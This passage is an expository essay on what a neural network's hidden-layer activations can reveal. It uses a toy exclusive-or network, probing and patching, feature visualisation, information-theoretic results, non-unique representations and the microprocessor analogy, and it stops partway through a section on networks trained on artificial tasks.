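# Does looking at a neural network's intermediate layers show what it computes?

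## What can be seen inside a network, and what would count as insight

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. The layers between the input and the output are called intermediate, or hidden, layers. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good, so nobody decides what the hidden units will do.

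Anyone who runs a neural network can record every activation in its hidden layers, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces efforts to interpret such recordings to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton studied how networks spread a concept over several units. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualized what the image classifier AlexNet responded to, and found that early layers responded to edges and later layers to more complex patterns. Soon afterwards Karpathy and others examined individual units in text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

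We can see something in a network's intermediate layers, but people disagree about whether seeing it amounts to knowing how the network gets from input to output. In a small enough network it does, and by studying one we can also see what we fail to learn from looking at a large one.

### A network that a person can read

The task is to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input, x1 and x2, is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and the output y should be 1 if exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. Cinar and Gaussier (2017), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, teach this example from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. One hidden layer with two units is enough:

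h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2h2

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all other numbers unchanged. The network has only four possible inputs, so a table can show everything it does with them.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

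A person can work out the method from this table in about a minute. The first unit counts the inputs that are on. The second is active only when both are on. The output is the count, minus 2 if both are on, so it is 0 instead of 2 in that case.

The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, or vector, which is (2, 1) for the last row. Researchers call this vector a representation when they think of it as carrying information about the input. Here it carries less information than the input did, because the two middle rows both give (1, 0) and it is impossible to determine from this layer alone which of the two inputs was on.

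### Information the network does not use

Suppose the layer had a third unit, h3 = ReLU(x1), with an outgoing weight of zero. Its activation would equal x1 but would not affect the output.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input from a layer's activations, without changing the network. Researchers usually run the network on many inputs for which the property is known, record the activations, fit the probe to them (often by logistic regression), and measure its accuracy on inputs not used for fitting. In the three-unit layer, a probe that gives h3 a weight of 1 and the other units 0 predicts x1 correctly every time. A second probe recovers x2 by computing h1 − h3. Both properties can therefore be decoded from the layer, but y is exactly what it was before because nothing downstream depends on h3.

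A probe's high accuracy therefore doesn't establish whether the network uses the information the probe found. Controls are also needed to show that the probe did not find it in noise. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophy, neuroscience and computer science use the word "representation", distinguishes states that carry information, states that carry it in a form some later process could use, and states that actually affect what the system does. The unit h3 carries information about x1 in the most convenient form possible but does not affect what the network does. Some researchers would still call it a representation of x1 and others would not. Baker and colleagues don't choose between the looser and stricter usages, because each suits different research.

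To find out whether the network uses a unit, one can change the unit's activation and watch the output. For the input (1, 1), y is 0. Setting h2 to zero while leaving h1 at 2 changes y to 2, but setting h3 to any value leaves y at 0. Replacing an activation with one from a run on another input is called patching. Setting h2 to zero here is the same as patching in its activation from (1, 0). Barez and colleagues define the effect of a patch as the original score minus the score after replacement. With y as the score, the effect is −2 for h2 and 0 for h3.

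These interventions can mislead even in a network this small. Setting h2 to zero on the input (0, 1) changes nothing because h2 is already zero, so a null result on one input doesn't show that the unit is useless. And no input in the table produces the activations (2, 0), so the intervention forces the network into a state it would not reach by itself. Its behavior there may or may not reveal much about how it normally runs.

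A careful reader could have told from the table alone that h3 doesn't affect the output. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) happen to give the same h1 and h2 but different values of h3, and the output is the same for both. In a large network, two inputs almost never produce activations that differ in just one unit, so researchers have to change the unit themselves.

### Why the table stops being readable

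The first difficulty with a real network is the number of activations. Fleuret's *Looking at activations* gives counts for two image classifiers. LeNet, an early network, takes in a handwritten digit as 784 numbers and turns it into up to 18,000 in a single layer. ResNet152, which is much deeper, takes in a photograph as about 150,000 numbers and turns it into up to 800,000. Reading that one layer's activations for one photograph, at one per second, would take more than nine days.

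The toy network's table covered every possible input, but a complete table here would also be impossibly long. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit could only be black or white, there would be about 10^236 different images, so any recording is a small sample of what the network might do.

The biggest difficulty is probably that the columns no longer have names. "Number of inputs on" is a phrase people already had, but in image networks, as Fleuret notes, the coding is distributed over many channels and a single channel usually has no clear meaning. Researchers dispute how often a single unit does have a clear meaning, and whether it has several. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes raw activation vectors as "just vectors of unitless numbers", which is a fair description of what a person sees at first.

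### Aids to looking

For these reasons hardly anybody inspects bare activations. People look at something made from them.

The most direct way to look at a layer is to draw its activations as heat maps. An image network runs the same detector at every position, so each detector's activations (a channel) form a small picture that is bright where the detector responded. In Fleuret's pictures of LeNet, the first layer picks out the edges of the digit, and the maps after the second set of filters are harder to interpret, though occasionally a deep channel is easy. In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues found one in the fifth layer of a network much like AlexNet. It responded to the faces of people, lions and cats, although "face" was not one of the 1,000 categories the network was trained to recognise.

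Top-activating examples are the inputs from a dataset on which a unit responds most strongly. The viewer looks through them for what they have in common. Feature visualisation uses a synthetic image instead. A program changes the pixels of an initial image step by step to maximise a(x) − R(x), where a(x) is the unit's activation on image x and R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) prefers synthetic images because dataset examples can share something incidental. If a unit's ten strongest photographs all show dogs on grass, the viewer can't tell from them whether the unit responds to the dogs or the grass. The article pairs every unit with its synthetic image, so a viewer sees a picture of a floppy ear instead of an index number. It also advises against replacing the picture with a word, which can hide differences between units. For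 example, GoogLeNet, the image classifier it studies, has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it.

Both aids would mislead about the toy network. h1 and h2 both respond most strongly to the input (1, 1), and a synthetic input optimised for either unit, with values kept between 0 and 1, would end up there too. A viewer shown only these inputs would label both units "both inputs on". That label is right for h2 but wrong for h1, and with it the network's method makes no sense. The units differ in what they do at moderate activation, which neither aid shows.

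To view a whole layer, people use algorithms such as t-SNE and UMAP to plot its activation vectors as dots on a plane, trying to keep similar vectors close together. When Fleuret maps a 66-layer classifier this way, the categories are thoroughly mixed at the input and separate layer by layer. An activation atlas adds pictures to such a map. To make one, researchers ran a million photographs through GoogLeNet, kept the activation vector from one random position in each, and laid the vectors out with UMAP. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and made a feature visualisation of each average. The resulting images change gradually across the grid, from fur to paws to ground to beach. In a middle layer, the regions that contribute to the classification "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water, and the windows contribute even more to "streetcar".

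An activation atlas shows only the activations that its million photographs produced. A viewer can trace paths across the flattened map, but *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* notes that it is not known what those paths correspond to in the original layer, which has hundreds of dimensions. Every method of reducing a layer to something a person can take in has similar limits. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explains that, in GoogLeNet, tens of thousands of neurons are too many to view, even the hundreds of channels can overwhelm a viewer, and any way of grouping them loses information.

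### Tests of insight

Whether a viewer has learned anything from all this is an empirical question, and the standard for judging it should not depend on how enlightening the picture felt. Three tests are enough, and a person can pass one and fail another.

The first is predicting how the network will respond to new inputs. In the toy case, a new input could be (0.5, 0.5), where both inputs are half on. Someone who knows only that the network detects "exactly one input on" has little basis for predicting the output, but someone who has read the method can work out that h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, and predict an output of 1. For real models, Barez and colleagues propose measuring how often people predict correctly with an explanation and subtracting how often they do so without one. The subtraction matters because people can learn a good deal about a model just by watching its inputs and outputs.

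Another test is naming the internal causes of an output. For example, y is zero for (1, 1) because h2 subtracts the 2 that h1 adds, and setting h2 to zero confirms this. It would be wrong to say that y is zero because h3 is active, even though h3 is active on that input.

The last test is finding a fault that nobody pointed out. It is the hardest, because the viewer knows neither where to look nor whether there is anything to find. The toy network has such a fault: it treats two half-on inputs as if exactly one were on, because it responds only to their sum. This can be seen in the equations but not in the four rows of the table. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a more serious case, a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. This matched the data, because hospitals had treated asthmatics more aggressively. A test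 score would therefore not have revealed the problem, but using the model to decide who gets treated first would have been dangerous.

Lipton's essay is best known for distinguishing three senses in which a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton used "algorithmic transparency" to mean an understanding of the *learning* algorithm, such as a proof that training will converge to a unique solution, which exists for linear models but not for deep networks. In later work such as *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), the term refers to the procedure by which the trained model gets from input to output, which is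 closer to what a person reads off the toy table.

These notions do not correspond exactly to the tests. Anyone with a pencil can simulate the toy network, and so predict its every response, without knowing why it works. Naming causes requires something like decomposability, but Lipton warns that even in a linear model, the weight linking flu vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether age is among the other inputs. Finding the half-on fault requires understanding the algorithm in the later sense. Size matters for all of these notions, and Lipton argues that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep decision tree or a linear model with a huge number of inputs.

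Researchers disagree about how much looking inside a network helps in passing such tests. One view, which drove the "circuits" work of Chris Olah and colleagues from 2020, is that careful inspection reveals the mechanism, in the form of features a person can recognise, joined by algorithms a person can follow. A second view is that inspection gives partial, useful evidence that needs checking. Barez and colleagues see probes in roughly this way, as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions. A third, sceptical view is that inspection mostly gives a feeling of understanding.

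There is good evidence that people can feel they understand a model without being able to predict what it will do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict the outputs of models for text and tabular data. Only two clearly helped. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, helped with tabular data, and a method based on prototypes helped when people had to predict the response to an altered input. How highly people rated an explanation did not predict whether it helped them. The explanations concerned single predictions and were not displays of a layer, so the result supports the sceptics only indirectly, but it is a good reason not to rely on viewers' own reports that they understand.

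## Theory: what a layer's activations can settle in principle

Some questions about a network would remain unanswerable even if an observer could record a layer's activations on every possible input and had unlimited time and computing power to analyse them. Several mathematical results help identify these questions, and a reader can check many of the ideas on networks with two hidden units.

### Layers cannot add information

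In a simple network each layer takes its values from the layer before it and from nowhere else. The network is then a chain from the input X through layers L1, L2 and so on to the output Y. Let Z be some property of the input, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. The mutual information between Z and a layer L is

I(Z; L) = H(Z) − H(Z | L)

H(Z), the entropy, is the uncertainty about Z in bits before anyone looks at the layer, and H(Z | L) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, puts the layers in order:

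I(Z; X) ≥ I(Z; L1) ≥ I(Z; L2) ≥ … ≥ I(Z; Y)

Anyone who has L1 can compute L2 from it, so whatever L2 reveals about Z, L1 reveals too.

For the earlier toy network, which detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on, the amounts in bits are as follows if all four inputs are equally likely:

| Property | Input (x1, x2) | Hidden layer (h1, h2) | Output y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether x1 is on | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
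| Whether exactly one input is on | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hidden layer loses half a bit about x1 because (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the same activations. But the input holds the whole bit about the answer before the network computes anything. If a later layer contains information about Z, so does the input, such as the raw pixels of an image. Finding information about Z in a layer therefore doesn't by itself show what the network did.

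Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this into a challenge to probing. They considered BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and a linguistic property T such as the word's part of speech. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector twice, so that some function BERT⁻¹ recovers the sentence S from its vectors. Applying the inequality twice gives

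I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The sentence can be recovered from BERT's vectors, so they contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence does. This can be shown without training a probe, and even a perfect probe would teach us only about language, not about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues also rejected the common advice to keep probes simple. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

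*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the assumption of unique vectors for a related kind of model, the decoder-only transformer, which reads text from left to right and is the type behind most chatbots. Different prompts give different final vectors with probability one, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. The proof uses the fact that, for any two prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. It can't be zero everywhere, because at least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different vectors. Gradient descent does not push the weights onto the set where the distance is zero, so the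 result still holds after training.

Nikolaou and colleagues then compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair in which both prompts had the same vector. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) without an error, using the activations of one layer of GPT-2 Small at every position in the text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the probabilities the model outputs, so that in principle these also identify the prompt.

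Nikolaou and colleagues regard this as a sound foundation for probing, because a probe's failure cannot be due to missing information. But the theorem also covers untrained models. The last layer of a language model with random weights still contains all the information about grammar and sentiment that was in the prompt, even though the model can't complete a sentence. Finding information in a layer is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything.

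### Information that a limited reader can use

Pimentel and colleagues accepted that a good layer makes information easier to extract, and they named this as the problem to work on. Their experiments showed why ease of decoding matters. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context, on parts of speech in eleven languages. BERT did better in only five, and in several of the others it appeared to hold less information than fastText, which is impossible under the theory. They attributed this to the probe's finite training set, which kept it from extracting everything BERT's vectors held.

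Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a definition. Choose a family V of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Z | L) be the lowest average log loss that any of them can reach when predicting Z from the layer, and H_V(Z) the lowest they can reach without it. The usable information is the difference:

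I_V(L → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | L)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a limited V, processing can create usable information. For example, an enciphered message contains the same information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the cipher can't learn the plans until somebody decrypts it.

The toy network shows the same effect on a small scale. No straight line separates the inputs with exactly one on from the other two, so the best logistic regression on x1 and x2 gives every input a probability of one half. For linear probes, the input therefore has 0 bits of usable information about the answer. The hidden layer's possible activations are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). A line separates (1, 0) from the other two, so the usable information rises to 1 bit. This increase reflects the network's computation, and it does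 not appear in the mutual information.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) proposed a measure that also depends on how many labelled examples the observer has. When examples are very scarce, BERT's large vectors lead the learner to overfit and predict worse than if it had ignored them. With unlimited examples and a flexible enough learner, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information, and the original puzzle remains.

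I_V is a better measure of what a layer has achieved, but it means that the amount of information in a layer has no single value. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) defines decodability as a joint property of the representation, the family of decoders and the tolerated error. One argument for linear decoders is that the next layer also starts by taking weighted sums, so it could extract whatever a linear probe finds.

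Even when a quantity is easy to decode from a layer, the computation may have happened elsewhere. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) examined small networks trained on tasks such as estimating one quantity from two noisy cues. Earlier researchers had concluded that such networks represent probabilities, because a module trained on two cues could be reused with a third and still support optimal estimates. Kalburge and Lengyel pointed out that a layer that only copies its inputs would also pass this test. They called the mistake the "readout fallacy" and also required the layer to discard what the task does not need. The networks did not meet this requirement and mostly recoded their inputs. A language model's layers discard nothing in principle, so for these models the requirement, too, has to be relative to some limited decoder.

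When a model's output is wrong but one of its layers contains the right answer, the output scores may still contain that answer too, so the error alone doesn't show that the information was lost after that layer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give an example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let the final layer equal Z, and let the model score its two options as (0, Z − 2). The first option always wins, so the model is wrong half the time, yet the second score reveals Z exactly. They also ran a small test on the language model Pythia-1.4B, using questions about which items in the prompt were paired. On the fully trained model's 193 wrong answers, a decoder trained on the final layer had no detectable advantage over one trained on the scores.

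### One function, many representations

The arguments so far concern what can be read from one given layer. It is also possible to change the layer without changing what the network does. Take the function f(x) = x1 + x2 and a network without ReLU whose hidden units are simply (x1, x2), with readout weights (1, 1). Multiply the hidden units by the matrix

A = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], whose inverse is A⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]

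The hidden units become (2x1 + x2, x1 + x2). Multiplying the readout by the inverse to compensate gives (1, 1)A⁻¹ = (0, 1). The output is 0·(2x1 + x2) + 1·(x1 + x2) = x1 + x2, as before.

A person who inspected the two networks would describe them differently. In the original, each hidden unit holds one input and the readout adds them. After the change, one hidden unit already holds the sum, and another responds strongly to both inputs but has no effect on the output. Both descriptions are correct. The function doesn't determine the mechanism, but someone who has the weights as well as the activations can tell which mechanism a given network uses.

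The same trick works with any invertible matrix. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every way a linear network with one hidden layer can solve a task with the least possible error. Many of these solutions allow almost any hidden representation. For a network that learned where items belong in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arrange the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct.

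They asked whether some practical pressure would rule the elephants out. Good performance on new data does not, and neither does robustness to noise in the input. For the least-error solutions, the expected loss under input noise depends only on the product of the two weight matrices, which is the function itself. Noise in the *weights* is different. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss grows with

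‖W1X‖² + ‖W2‖²

where W1 and W2 are the input and readout weights, X is the matrix of training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This is easy to compute for the addition example with training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The third row below gives the solution with the lowest cost. The similarity column gives the cosine of the angle between the hidden vectors for the two inputs.

| Hidden units | Readout | Similarity of (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Cost under weight noise |
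| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1, x2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2x1 + x2, x1 + x2 | 0, 1 | 0.95 | 8 |
| 0.84(x1 + x2), 0 | 1.19, 0 | 1 | 2.83 |

The most robust network keeps only the sum, which is all the task needs. Braun and colleagues proved that this holds generally for their linear networks. Weight noise selects solutions whose pattern of similarities between inputs depends only on the training data. It does not determine what individual units do, since rotating the hidden layer leaves the network equally robust. For example, two units each carrying 0.59(x1 + x2) would do equally well. An observer could therefore trust the overall geometry of such a layer but learn little from any one unit.

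ReLU removes much of this freedom, because cutting negative numbers to zero and then mixing units gives a different result from mixing them first. Many changes still leave the outputs the same. One can reorder the units, double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, split a unit in two, or add units with no outgoing weights, like h3 in the toy network. Braun and colleagues used such changes to give a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden units a new pattern of similarities that no longer reflected the task, while its outputs stayed exactly the same. They also adjusted a classifier until its activations on 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. That adjustment had to preserve only the predicted classes, not the exact outputs, and it did so on the whole training set.

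### Computing on numbers nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, is the extreme case of a mismatch between representation and computation. The simplest form of RSA, a widely used cipher, already allows this for multiplication. With a very small key, RSA can encrypt a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 7 becomes 13. Multiplying 8 by 13 gives 104, which leaves a remainder of 5, and 5 is the encryption of 14. Someone watching would see 8, 13 and 5 and not know that the machine had multiplied 2 by 7. Real keys are far longer, and the schemes that followed Craig Gentry's work in 2009 can carry out any combination of additions and multiplications.

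*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that a system can compute with features that have no simple format anywhere inside it. After every step, the encrypted state corresponds exactly to the state of an ordinary computation, but only someone with the key can see the correspondence. Someone probing the system without the key would find nothing, and could wrongly conclude that it doesn't compute with those features.

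Lampinen and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that trained networks work like homomorphic encryption. Such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they tentatively suggest that a similar computational burden pushes brains and neural networks towards simpler formats. This seems right for encryption itself. A network has a fixed number of layers, ordinary training does not reward it for hiding anything, and using most of its capacity for secrecy would make it worse at its task. A network that takes in and puts out plain text would also have to contain its own decryption step, so the key would be somewhere in its weights. The argument is weaker against formats that are easy to compute but hard for people to interpret, such as a property spread over hundreds of units or stored along a curve.

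### What the strongest response determines

Feature visualisation shows the input that activates a unit most, which is only a small part of the unit's behavior. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether a viewer could use this kind of information to predict the unit's activation f(x) for a new image x. They treated f as a function from images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. They gave the viewer the exact inputs with the highest and lowest activation, along with both activations, which is more than the method usually provides.

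The viewer can always guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that without further knowledge of the unit, no strategy can guarantee a smaller error, because for every unit f and every way of interpreting the visualisation, there is another unit f′ with the same visualisation for which the worst error is at least half the range. Even knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network trained to minimise its error on a dataset does not help. The viewer also cannot reliably tell whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

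An example with two pixels shows how little is needed. Let

f(x) = 0.9x1 + 0.1x2 and g(x) = 0.1x1 + 0.9x2

Both units reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. But at (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The visualisation doesn't distinguish them even though they are weighted sums without a ReLU, which are about the simplest units possible.

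The method is fully reliable only if the viewer already knows that the function is constant or a straight-line function of a single number, since two points determine a line. It is partly reliable if the viewer knows a limit on how fast the activation can change between images. If that limit is low enough, the viewer can tell which extreme a new image is closer to. Assuming that the unit is monotonic or convex is not enough.

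Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations unrelated to its normal behavior. The theorem does not depend on such tampering, but it assumes that the viewer sees only inputs that produce extreme activations, so it would not apply to a viewer who also saw inputs that produce intermediate ones. In the two-pixel example, seeing the activation for (1, 0) is enough to resolve the ambiguity. A guarantee is also a demanding standard, and experiments with viewers are needed to find out whether visualisations help people predict ordinary units in ordinary networks.

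### When several algorithms fit

Changing activations and watching the output gives stronger evidence than looking at them, and it might single out the right explanation. Causal abstraction is the most ambitious attempt to do this. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate steps, and an alignment map that translates a layer's activations into the values of those steps and back. The researcher then replaces one step's value with its value from another input, translates the result back into activations, and runs the rest of the network. The test succeeds if the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The share of tests that succeed is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

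Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, then any network can be mapped onto any algorithm. The main assumptions, which are fairly weak, are that different inputs give different activations, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for language models, and that the rest of the network can produce every possible output. Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's intermediate steps itself and then produce activations that lead the network to the desired output. A successful mapping therefore doesn't show that the network computes those steps.

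Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights. The task was to identify who receives something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to …", where the answer is Mary. A random network can't do this, but the interchange intervention accuracy was still 100% with a non-linear map.

Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but it requires assuming that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that some features are not stored this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. But they also found that as training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The complexity of the map needed may therefore be more informative than the score.

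More than one explanation can fit the same network even without exotic maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied networks that were trained on simple logical functions and were small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. Several circuits (subsets of the network) reproduced the same behavior, one circuit could have more than one interpretation, and several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network.

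The toy network from the previous section has the same problem. Its output is h1 − 2h2, and the natural reading was "count the inputs that are on, and subtract 2 if both are". The output also equals u − h2, where u = h1 − h2. Since u is 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for the other three inputs, it represents "at least one input is on", and the output can be read as "at least one is on, but not both". Swapping in the value of u from another input while holding h2 fixed changes the output just as the second algorithm predicts. The first algorithm passes the corresponding test with h1. Both algorithms use linear maps and pass every intervention, but the network counts its inputs only under the first.

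Either account is enough for predicting or controlling the network, because both predict the output on all four inputs and each can be translated into the other. The choice between them matters more when a conclusion depends on a particular intermediate step, for example that a model represents a user's age before it gives advice. Supporting such a conclusion requires showing that an algorithm with that step fits the network, and also ruling out algorithms without it that fit equally well.

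### Does understanding have to be short?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, raised the different objection that a trained network may have no description short enough for a person to understand. A programmer can write a network that learns to recognise objects, together with its training procedure, in fewer than 100 lines of code. After training, the network holds what it has learned about many kinds of objects in millions of weights, which is more than anyone can keep in mind. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommended studying the learning procedure instead, and suggested that neuroscientists do the same with brains.

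The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how long an explanation of it has to be. A network that has memorised a million random yes-or-no labels almost certainly has no short explanation, because there are 2^1,000,000 possible lists of labels and far fewer descriptions that are much shorter than a million bits. But a linear network with 1,000 hidden units that adds two numbers has 3,000 weights and can be explained in one line.

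Even the memorising network has a short, partial explanation: it stores a label for each item and looks it up. Someone who knew only this couldn't predict a single label, because it leaves out which labels were stored. But they might be able to find the weights behind a particular answer, or an item stored under the wrong label. The argument therefore puts a much stronger limit on understanding a network well enough to predict every output than on naming causes or finding faults.

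The recommended alternative is also less compact than it looks, because the 100 lines of code cannot produce the trained network without the training data, which usually takes up far more space. The code alone passes none of the three tests of insight. Someone who read only the pneumonia model's training code would not have discovered that the model rated asthma patients as low-risk, because it learned this from the hospital records. Another difficulty, from the work of Braun and colleagues, is that networks with very different hidden layers can satisfy the same training objective.

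### From possible networks to trained ones

The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues covers practically every network that random initialisation and ordinary training produce. The elephants, homomorphic encryption and the twin unit f′ show only that a network can have a given function and a misleading interior, so nobody can infer one from the other by logic alone. They do not show how often training produces such networks. Braun and colleagues needed a separate optimisation procedure to produce their elephants in the digit classifier. Before they applied it, the network had been trained from small initial weights, and the similarities in its hidden layer followed the digit classes.

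Training also seems to favour certain formats, since separately trained systems often end up with similar representations. Lampinen and colleagues consider two explanations. Learning and efficiency may constrain all such systems in the same way, which would make them easier to interpret. Or the similarity may come mostly from the simplest features, which tend to dominate a layer's activations even when harder ones matter just as much to the output.

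Geirhos and colleagues made feature visualisations for the output units of an unmodified GoogLeNet, since the correct label for each of these units is known. They compared the activations these images caused in earlier layers with those caused by real photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a synthetic image were about as similar to those for photographs of its class as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. In that network, the synthetic image and the photographs therefore activate the same output unit by largely different routes.

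## Tests on systems whose workings are known

No one has a known correct explanation of a large neural network to check against, so it is hard to tell whether a method of looking inside one gives correct explanations. Researchers can instead test the method on a system they already understand. This idea is older than most of today's methods. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik jokingly asked whether a biologist could fix a radio, and *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) applied the joke to neuroscience. In the joke, an engineer would trace the components and draw the circuit, while a biologist would remove one transistor from each of a hundred radios and report that the resulting buzz was statistically significant.

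The tests differ in how much people know about the system being studied. The designers of a microprocessor know how it works at every level. When researchers train a network on an artificial task, they know exactly what function it should compute, but they still have to find out how. If a network's weights are random, they know it has learned nothing, so an analysis that finds learned knowledge in it is wrong.

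### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original video games. Jonas and Kording treated the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviors of an animal. They could record the activity of every transistor and disable any of them.

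"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports disabling a simulated chip's transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 186 stopped only one. Each of those 186 does something much more basic than run a particular game, such as helping to add two bits, and one game happened to depend on it during the ten seconds tested when the others did not. A neuroscientist with these results might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong, one of the three games.

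Jonas and Kording also plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. Of their tests, this is the most similar to testing what a unit in a neural network responds to. A few transistors switched on much more often at a particular brightness, and the paper shows five of them. None of the five was directly involved in setting the brightness, and the pattern probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

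Other methods covered the whole chip. One summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Another, Granger causality, tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers (small stores for numbers) influence the accumulator, where the chip collects results, but it missed the reverse influence when the chip ran Pitfall.

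The methods found real structure, but they did not lead to the explanation engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out.

Jonas and Kording agree that brains differ from processors in being analog, far more parallel and the product of evolution. But they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand than a brain, because it has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time and researchers can run any experiment on it.

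The chip is an imperfect analogy for a neural network because its games were stored on cartridges. It could have run any other program just as well, so it is not surprising that no transistor has a function specific to Donkey Kong. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, so there is more reason to expect some of its units to specialise. Jonas and Kording also knew beforehand how the chip worked, and judged for themselves that their results fell short of explaining it. They did not test whether someone unfamiliar with processors could have worked it out.

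In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording thought that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running. A better theory would also have helped, because anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

### Strong signals and weak ones

Networks trained on artificial tasks avoid the cartridge problem. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained many of them for *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). Lampinen and colleagues later discussed what the results mean for studying a system through its representations.

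In one experiment, a small network computes two features of a list of binary inputs. The easy feature is a linear function of the inputs and the hard one is highly nonlinear. The network gets both right on every new input, and each output is a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer. But the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature for only about 5%.

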